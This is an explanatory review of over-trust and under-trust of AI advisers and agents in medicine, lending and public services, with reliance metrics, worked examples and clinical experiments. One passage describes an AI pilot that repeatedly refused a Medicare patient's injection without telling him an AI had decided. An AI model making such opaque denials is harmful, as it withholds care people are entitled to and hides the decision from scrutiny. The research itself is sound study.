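# Over-trust and Under-trust in AI Agents in Healthcare, Finance and Government

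## What it means to trust an AI agent too much or too little

People over-trust an AI system when they expect more of it than it can deliver, and under-trust it when they expect less. Professionals in medicine, finance and public administration now routinely have to decide what to do with a machine's output. Radiologists read scans beside software that marks suspicious areas, loan officers see a computed risk score, and officials receive a system's recommendation on a claim. They will act on the system's mistakes if they trust it too much and reject correct answers if they trust it too little.

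A 2013 overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) involved both too little trust in a computer system and too much. A physician meant to order one antibiotic pill for a boy in the hospital, but an input error turned the order into 38.5 pills. The record system correctly raised alerts. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports that the physician and the pharmacist passed over them, in a hospital where staff saw so many trivial alerts that a serious one looked like all the rest. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, then trusted the system too much. She thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she scanned the barcode, the system confirmed 39 pills, and she gave him all of them. He had a seizure and stopped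 breathing, but survived. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) also reports that he received 39 pills instead of one. The software was an ordinary electronic record, not AI, but people make the same two mistakes with AI.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most researchers on automation use "trust" to mean a person's belief or expectation that a system will do a task well, and they usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent can be a human or a machine. Some philosophers object that real trust requires good will on the other side, so nobody can trust a machine, but the empirical research needs only the weaker sense of trust as an expectation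 about performance.

Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's output or letting it act. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the case at hand, which may differ from its overall reliability. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on the common four-fifths of cases and only 70% on the rest. A doctor who always gives it 90% confidence is right about the average but miscalibrated on every patient, slightly too wary of the tool on common cases and far too confident in it on unusual ones. Lee and See call the missing quality specificity, meaning that trust should differ between a system's functions and change when conditions do. A related quality, which they call resolution, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes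 good performance from bad.

They also describe three bases for trust: performance (the system's track record), process (how the system works and whether its method suits the situation), and purpose (what its designers built it to do). Trust that rests on a track record alone tends to be fragile.

People do not always act on what they believe about a system, because other factors also affect their behaviour. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Someone may trust a system but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people act on their trust. Levitt, by contrast, doubted the dose but complied because the person who could have resolved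 her doubts was busy.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so those who expressed more trust in automation did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A survey in which doctors express confidence in an AI tool is therefore weak evidence of how much they depend on it on the ward.

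Good calibration does not guarantee good results either. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points to conflicting findings on this and offers one explanation. If the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when to doubt the machine does not help, because the person's own answer would also be wrong. It can even be sensible to rely on a system that performs worse than the person would, if this frees attention for something more important.

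### From misuse and disuse to algorithm aversion

The vocabulary comes from research on automation in cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways the use of automation goes wrong, which they called misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

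Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms. Suppose ten of every 10,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and an alarm catches nine of them but also sounds for 5% of the healthy patients. It will sound about 509 times, only nine of them correctly. A nurse who learns to ignore it will be right about 98 times in 100, but will miss the nine patients it caught. Parasuraman and Riley complained that whoever sets the alarm's threshold often forgets how rare the condition is. On that account, the nurse's distrust is a reasonable response to a bad setting, and training her to respect the alarm would not fix the setting.

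Seven years later, Lee and See connected misuse and disuse to trust. Trust that exceeds a system's capabilities can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them can lead to disuse. As an example of misuse, they cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. As an example of disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See proposed aiming for appropriate reliance rather than more trust, a distinction that much writing on AI "adoption" still blurs.

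Later work named under-reliance "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes the typical trigger as one visible failure, after which people abandon an otherwise accurate system. In some experiments, however, people preferred advice they believed came from an algorithm.

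Ahmed and colleagues group over-trust and under-trust together as trust miscalibration, the first of six risks they find across fields where people work with AI. The other five are cognitive burden, gaps in accountability, the erosion of human skill, goals that diverge from human values, and anxiety about the technology. They place these risks along a lifecycle that runs from dividing up the work, through interaction and feedback, to long-term adoption, and they propose that one risk sets off another. For instance, an overloaded clinician who has no capacity to read a long explanation of an AI's recommendation accepts the recommendation as a shortcut. An explanation meant to improve calibration may therefore worsen it. This chain is plausible, but they say the strength and direction of such links remain largely untested. Their synthesis covers healthcare and the high-stakes public sector,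 mostly defence, and does not treat finance separately.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong, as with Levitt's 39 pills. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning.

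The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in an experiment she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the session's 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Researchers in this field routinely plant such errors because they need to know exactly when the machine is wrong.

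Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six silent events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The wrong instructions caused more errors. Students followed an average of 3.9 of the six, nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. Yet when Skitka asked them afterwards how accurate the aid had been, they guessed about 81%, below the true figure of 94%. They had over-relied on the aid even though their questionnaire answers showed under-trust.

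The students had some reason to rely on the aid, since checking a gauge took attention away from the target and the aid was usually right, though perhaps some of their reliance was irrational. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses, against 83.7 for those without. The aid helped overall but led to errors that would rarely have happened without it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra errors do, and in a simulation they do none. The participants were also students, not pilots, so the rates themselves should not be applied to a hospital.

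The same combination of low trust and high reliance appears among professionals. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied software that marks possible cancers on mammograms for specialists, who then decide whether to recall the woman for tests. They found automation bias even though the specialists said they mistrusted the tool, and they reject complacency as the explanation. One mechanism they suggest is that specialists spend time explaining away false marks, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. Another is that a specialist's threshold shifts, so that a moderately suspicious patch she would have acted on without the software no longer seems enough unless the software marks it too. Training specialists to be less trusting would not address either mechanism. Average results can hide these effects,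 since the software reduced errors by some specialists on some cases and increased them for others.

Most of the AI literature uses "reliance" both for acting on a warning and for doing nothing because no warning came. Alberdi and colleagues adopt a narrower usage, in which the first is "compliance" and only the second is "reliance". In that usage, undue compliance leads to errors of commission and undue reliance leads to errors of omission.

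### Systems that advise and agents that act

The mammogram software marks an area and leaves the decision to a specialist, but other systems act on their own. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of a hospital alert that automatically activated the rapid response team, the emergency staff who attend deteriorating patients. The change was associated with more activations and fewer inpatient deaths, but the association does not establish what caused the fall in deaths. If a busy nurse does nothing, the automatic call goes ahead, whereas an ordinary alert would be overridden.

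An AI agent goes further by planning and carrying out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases or payment systems, with limited human direction. Working with one involves delegation, which means letting it act before anyone has seen its output. The rapid response alert takes a single fixed action, so it is at most loosely related to such agents.

Over-reliance and under-reliance take different forms when a person delegates work to an AI agent instead of taking its advice. Over-relying on an adviser means making a bad decision at a particular moment, when the wrong answer is on the screen, whereas over-relying on an agent may mean granting it too much authority at the start or failing to step in later. The Royal Majesty shows how long such a failure to step in can last. Under-reliance may mean keeping back tasks that the agent would have done well, or redoing its work by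 hand. Trust is also harder to calibrate when several agents pass work to one another, since, as Ahmed and colleagues note, one agent's error becomes the next one's input, and the supervisor has to judge the whole chain. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* treats full automation as often the best solution for rigid tasks in which failure is unlikely, but much clinical and official work does not fit that description.

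Most experiments have tested how people respond to AI advice. Evidence on how people supervise agents is newer and more limited, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

### What healthcare, finance and government have in common

In all three sectors, a wrong decision can do serious harm. A medical error can cause bodily harm, which is often permanent. Money lost through a financial error can in principle be repaid, but a family wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house for good. A public agency can wrongly take away someone's income or liberty, and a successful appeal does not return the months spent without them.

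The person who judges an AI's output is usually not the one harmed by a mistake. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful spinal condition. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, was running an AI pilot meant to cut wasteful procedures. The pilot refused him a steroid injection three times, even after his doctors sent more documentation, and he learned that an AI had made the decision only at the third refusal. Unlike some bank customers, a claimant like Magnuson cannot easily go elsewhere. In lending, a bad loan costs the lender money, while a wrongful refusal mainly harms the applicant, so the lender has more reason to worry about bad loans. The clearest exception is the private investor who follows a robo-adviser (an automated investment service) and loses her own savings.

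Feedback often arrives late or never, which makes it hard to learn how far to trust a system. The San Francisco overdose became apparent within hours, but a cancer that a radiologist misses may take years to surface. A loan can also take years to go bad, and a rejected applicant can't show that he would have repaid. Market swings can make good investment advice look bad for a long time. A government agency may learn of a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals, and a judge who detains a defendant before trial cannot find out whether he would have come back to court. In lending and detention, the decision-maker therefore sees the system's mistakes about people it let through but not its mistakes about people it turned away.

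Finally, someone is formally responsible for the decision, whatever the AI agent recommended. In medicine that is often an individual clinician. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow advice she does not believe. In finance, the responsibility usually rests with the regulated firm as well as the adviser or loan officer. In government, it rests with the official or judge whose name is on the decision and the agency that has to defend it on appeal.

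## When reliance on AI is appropriate and how it is measured

The person responsible for a decision has to choose, case by case, between the AI's answer and their own. If mistakes in either direction are equally harmful, they should follow the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right about that case, even if it is sometimes wrong. For example, if a tool gets 70% of a certain kind of claim right, a trainee who gets 60% right should follow it, but a veteran who gets 85% right should not.

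How far a user can apply this rule to single cases depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person could spot, from random errors, which don't. If all of a tool's errors are random, the user can do no better than always follow whichever is right more often, the tool or their own judgement. If the tool goes wrong mainly on scans from one make of machine, a user who knows this can overrule it on those scans and do better than either would alone.

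*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares expected payoffs instead of the chance of being right, because different errors rarely cause equal losses. Suppose a tool reports a scan as clear and puts the chance of cancer at 5%. If a missed cancer is fifty times as bad as a needless recall, the doctor should recall the patient even though the scan is probably clear, because the expected loss from not recalling (5% × 50 = 2.5) is greater than the expected loss from recalling (95% × 1 = 0.95).

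The rule is to judge a decision by what the person could have known at the time. If a tool has a 95% chance of being right and a doctor has a 70% chance, she relies on it appropriately by following its advice, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Research usually defines appropriate reliance instead as accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Guo and colleagues argue that this definition leads to contradictions. In several studies, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet the researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance.

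### Over-reliance, under-reliance, RAIR and RSR

Most experimenters score reliance in hindsight, by whether the AI's answer was correct, because they know the correct answers but seldom know what each participant could have worked out. The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its correct answers that they reject.

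These rates lump together two situations that Schemmer and colleagues want to keep apart. One doctor would have missed the cancer anyway, and the AI misses it too. Another had the right diagnosis and gave it up on the AI's advice. Both have accepted a wrong answer, but the AI did harm only in the second case. To separate them, the experimenter asks participants to answer first, shows them the advice, and lets them answer again. Two measures then use only the cases in which one side was right and the other wrong:

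- **RAIR (relative AI reliance):** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **RSR (relative self-reliance):** of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A score of 100% on both means that the person took all the good advice on offer and none of the bad.

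Both measures require a first answer, given before the person sees the AI's advice. Many workplaces never record one because the advice is on the screen from the start. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that people who have already given an answer may stick to it. That would lower RAIR and raise RSR, so experiments that ask for a first answer may make people look more stubborn than they are at work. When someone delegates a whole task to an agent, there is no first answer, so nobody can calculate either measure unless a person does a sample of the work independently.

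### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a person working alone is right in 800, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 720 cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000), only the AI in 180, only the person in 80, and neither in 20. The AI's advice can change the result only in the 260 cases where the two disagree.

| How the person uses the AI | Right answers | Final agreement with the AI | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | RAIR | RSR |
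|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 800 | 74% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Always accepts it | 900 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always tells good advice from bad | 980 | 92% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Seldom switches | 807 | 77% | 31% | 18% | 10% | 86% |

The last row uses rates close to those that Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) measured among dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The person gains 18 of the 180 cases where only the AI was right and loses about 11 of the 80 where only she was right. She ends with about 807 right answers, seven more than without the AI and 93 fewer than if she had accepted every AI answer.

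Her over-reliance rate depends heavily on the denominator. She accepts 31% of the AI's wrong answers, but in 20 of those 31 cases she had already made the same mistake herself. In the other 11, she switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, which is 14% of the cases where she started out right and the AI was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies by Raees and Papangelis (2026), uses a formula that divides the same 11 cases by all 260 disagreements, which gives 4%. The gap is wider for under-reliance. She rejects 18% of the AI's right answers, but 90% of those that would have corrected her.

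The row for always accepting scores badly on two measures, with an over-reliance rate of 100% and an RSR of zero. But if nothing in the cases shows which answers are wrong, the acceptance rule recommends accepting everything, because the AI is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements. A low RSR alone is therefore not evidence that a person is gullible.

The rate of agreement with the AI does not show whether a person relied on it appropriately. Someone who ignores the AI still agrees with it in 74% of cases, because both are usually right. The person who seldom switches agrees in 77%, and another person with the same rate could have as few as 771 right answers or as many as 829, depending on which advice she took. Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker example, in which the AI is right in seven of ten cases and the person accepts seven of its ten recommendations. She gets all ten right if she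 accepts the seven correct recommendations and overrides the rest, but only four if she accepts the three wrong ones and four of the correct ones. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed still report the agreement rate, and eight report how often people switched to the AI's answer, which also does not show whether switching was right.

How often a person agrees with an AI does limit how accurate they can be. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a person who overrides it in more than 20% cannot outperform it. At best, overrides in 10% of cases correct all its mistakes, and the rest, which make up more than 10% of cases, replace right answers with wrong ones. The person in the last row overrides the AI in 23% of cases, so she could not outperform it whichever cases she chose to override.

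An overall score for "appropriate reliance" can also rise because people accept more advice, both right and wrong, if most of the advice is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. In one of these comparisons, they corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

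Guo and colleagues separate the two problems by defining a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she sides with the AI, then asking how well an ideal reasoner would do at that level. In the example, the person sides with the AI in 29 of 260 disagreements. Had she picked the best 29, she would have had 829 right answers. If the details of each case are enough to tell good advice from bad, the best possible score is 980. She falls 173 short of that, 151 because she sides with the AI too rarely (reliance loss) and 22 because she does so in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). Training her to spot the AI's errors would address only the discrimination loss, which is the smaller of the two.

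### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

Independence was a generous assumption, since a person and an AI that look at the same blurred scan will often both be wrong. If the AI is still right in 900 cases and the person in 800, but both are wrong in 80 cases instead of 20, perfect discrimination gives 920 right answers instead of 980. The most the person can add to the AI's score then falls from 80 cases to 20. If she was also wrong in every case where the AI was wrong, she could add nothing.

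Overlapping errors also make agreement between the person and the AI weaker evidence that an answer is right. When the two agree, the answer is right 97% of the time (720 of 740) if their errors are independent, but 91% of the time (780 of 860) with the overlapping errors. A person who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, a mistake known as correlation neglect, will be too confident. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this mistake among professional radiologists, who also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

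*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who double-counts the evidence she shares with an AI. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, and β the weight she puts on the AI's evidence, with 1 as full weight. A weak AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone once λ exceeds 1 − β/2, which is 50% at full weight and 75% at half weight. Some distrust can therefore protect a person who double-counts, and raising her trust to the "correct" level would make her decisions worse. With a strong AI, the same distrust reduces her accuracy.

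Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data on crowd workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. Yet the workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it warranted, and GPT-4o alone was more accurate (88.4%) than the workers who used it (85.1%). Kong and colleagues simulated the acceptance rule by always choosing the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

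With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers. A person's judgement of a particular answer can therefore be more useful than a well-calibrated average. The overlap was only 13% for Llama and 7% for GPT-4o, so these data are a better test of the claims about distrust than of those about double-counting.

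### When a check is worth its cost

Often the person can do more than choose between two answers. She can open the file, telephone the laboratory or redo the calculation. A check of this kind pays when

(chance of error) × (chance that the check catches it) × (loss from the error) > cost of the check.

Suppose an uncaught error costs 10,000, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check costs 50 in working time. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 80 on average, so it is worth making. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a check saves 40, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.625%. Accepting output without checking it is therefore not always over-reliance, and checking everything can be wasteful. Checking may also take attention rather than money, as it did for Skitka's students.

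The inequality assumes that a check never overturns a right answer. This assumption matters when the AI is usually right. If the AI's error rate is 1% and a checker wrongly overturns one right answer in 100, with the same loss of 10,000 each time, those mistakes cause an average loss of 99 per case (0.99 × 0.01 × 10,000), which is more than the 80 the check saves.

The calculation changes if the person who checks bears only a tenth of the loss and the patient, borrower or claimant bears the rest. At a 1% error rate, checking then saves her 8 but still costs her 50, so it benefits her only if the error rate exceeds 6.25%. Between 0.625% and 6.25%, checking is worthwhile overall but not for her. In the first worked example, the AI is wrong in 31% of the cases where it disagrees with her and in 2.7% of those where it agrees. She would check only the disagreements, although checking both is worthwhile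 overall. A quicker check, or paid time set aside by her employer, would reduce her cost, whereas urging her to be vigilant would not.

### Why trust drifts away from reliability

Even someone who starts with an accurate view of a tool may not keep it, partly because modern systems write well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tests whether explanations help when trust is low, summarises earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can also reduce scrutiny of its reasoning.

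Checking takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain. Raees and Papangelis give the example of someone who takes more care to avoid sending a boss an unprofessional email than to judge the mood of a tweet. But people who check less also find fewer mistakes. Suppose a tool is wrong in 1% of cases, and its user checks one case in ten and catches 80% of the errors there. She will find an error in only 0.08% of all cases, and has a 45% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without finding any. Finding none then seems to justify checking even less. The habit of approving an agent's requests without reading them may grow in the same way.

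When an AI system rarely makes errors, chance can lead one user to over-trust it and another to under-trust it, even if both check every case. At a 1% error rate, a user has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases (0.99 to the power of 100) and may then conclude that the system does not fail. About one user in ten will see an error within the first ten cases, and at that point will have seen the system fail at least 10% of the time. If the error is memorable, they may abandon the system, which is the typical path to algorithm aversion.

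A successful trial is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%. Differences between models also grew on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on all 16.

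About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. In most of the four-variant question families where one of the 12 best models had any failures, the model failed on only one variant and solved the other three every time. A loan officer who is satisfied with a tool after trying it on one application has therefore learned less than she may think about how it will handle a nearly identical one.

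A user's own sense of what is difficult is also a poor guide to where the AI will fail. People did worst on logic and mathematics and best on visual questions, while the models did the reverse. Combining the two should help because their errors should overlap less, but this difference also makes the AI's failures hard to foresee. The models also tended to fail on the same variants, so a second model is a weaker check than its accuracy suggests.

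Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong and gave the models no tools, so these figures are not failure rates for professional work. Nor do they show that people should have ignored the AI, because individual human testers were right 90.8% of the time on the original question in each family, less often than the best models on a single try. Consistency matters most when an agent carries out a long task unsupervised. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects errors, the whole task succeeds only 82% of the time.

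### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

The discussion so far assumes that there is a right answer and that the problem is knowing when the AI has it. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this makes trust calibration a poor general goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is in fact shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips on wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the AI was well placed, but it did not help him. He might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker, but the question of whether to trust the recommendation left out those options.

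Benk and Sokol accept calibration for "small-world" problems, in which the options, possible outcomes and goals are known. In "large-world" problems, where these are unknown, there may be no correct answer to score the AI against, the advice may change what the person wants, and the best option may be one that nobody has listed. Some professional decisions are large-world problems. For example, the right treatment can depend on how a patient weighs a longer life against the side effects, and nobody can calculate an RAIR for that decision.

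One reply is to formalise the problem better. In the framework of Guo and colleagues, the payoff can include the danger of being caught in a storm as well as the length of the path. Benk and Sokol anticipate this reply and answer that the framework works only once somebody has settled the options and payoffs. They are right, but institutions have often settled these before they bring in a tool, so the framework can still be used in many cases. There is an answer to whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a borrower will repay and whether a claimant's income is below the limit, even if it comes late.

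The better reply is that open-ended decisions also contain questions of this kind. The hiker still needs to know how much to trust the AI about distance. He mistook an answer about which path was shorter for an answer about which was safer. He had no reason to think the AI was reliable about safety, so he would have avoided this mistake if he had matched his trust to its reliability in the case at hand. The objection still holds when the goals themselves are in doubt. If a patient does not yet know what she wants from treatment, her doctor can judge the AI's forecasts perfectly and still help her choose badly.

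## Experiments with doctors and nurses

Experiments with clinicians have produced seemingly contradictory results. Some doctors adopted an AI's wrong diagnosis, while others kept their own wrong answer even with the right one on the screen. The results differ partly because of the clinicians and partly because of how researchers set up the experiments. All the systems discussed here only gave advice and did not act on cases by themselves.

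### Doctors who followed wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group was which, scored each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

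The group given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group's leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, which was optional, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect.

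Both groups in the trial had AI recommendations, so the 14-point gap between them does not measure the effect of wrong advice compared with having no AI. The gap includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm done by bad advice. For example, sound advice might have corrected a physician who would have missed a diagnosis on her own, while a planted error would have left her wrong. The course did not prevent the errors, but it may have made them less common. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

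Doctors who see only six cases have little chance to learn from a tool's mistakes. In a clinic, they may see which patients recover, which should help them spot a bad tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether it does in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited doctors online and asked each to treat 60 imaginary patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

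The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. On average, each doctor thus left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about seven more of those patients would have recovered with the drug. Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

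The labels looked right only because the doctors had given the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. At these treatment rates, a doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the others. To discover that the labels were wrong, she had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. Vinas and colleagues link this to an illusion of causality, in which people who often give a treatment and often see recoveries believe the treatment caused them. Patients in the first experiment missed a useful drug, while those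 in the second received a useless one, which in real life might replace a treatment that works.

The doctors had some reason to defer to the labels, since they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that following a classification system may be sensible in these conditions. This reasoning applies better to the first few patients than to the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

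It is less clear that AI in particular was responsible, because the same researchers had found the same pattern among members of the public in an earlier version of the task that did not present the labels as an AI's work. An experiment with chest X-rays also suggests that people can over-rely on advice from any source. Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes how radiologists and other physicians received diagnostic advice attributed either to an AI or to a fellow radiologist. Sánchez reports that wrong advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

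The best-known earlier evidence comes from a 2023 breast-screening study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well experience protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

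These were errors of commission, but an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews measured errors of omission. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed the cancer. This fits Alberdi and colleagues' suggestion that such software cuts short the search of an image. However, the size of the drop is uncertain because the study had ten readers and used a set of cases chosen to contain many errors.

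### Doctors who ignored right advice

Under-reliance can be just as strong. In 2023, Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". The dermatologists answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer on a slider beside theirs and could revise their own. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time. The researchers had made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

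The dermatologists were right in 64% of cases before they saw the advice and 65% afterwards. In 1,384 cases they had been wrong and the AI was right, and they switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of them, an RAIR of 10.0%. In 569 cases they had been right and the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer in 487, an RSR of 85.6%. Over all 5,352 cases, they gained 54 right answers after seeing the advice, compared with the 815 they would have gained by accepting every recommendation.

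The scoring may slightly exaggerate their reluctance to change their answers. An answer in the middle fifth of the slider counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "benign" to "doubtful" on a cancer scored the same as if she had not moved. But on average the dermatologists moved their sliders only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's answer, so the scoring cannot be the main explanation. Those who said they trusted the system moved further, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variation.

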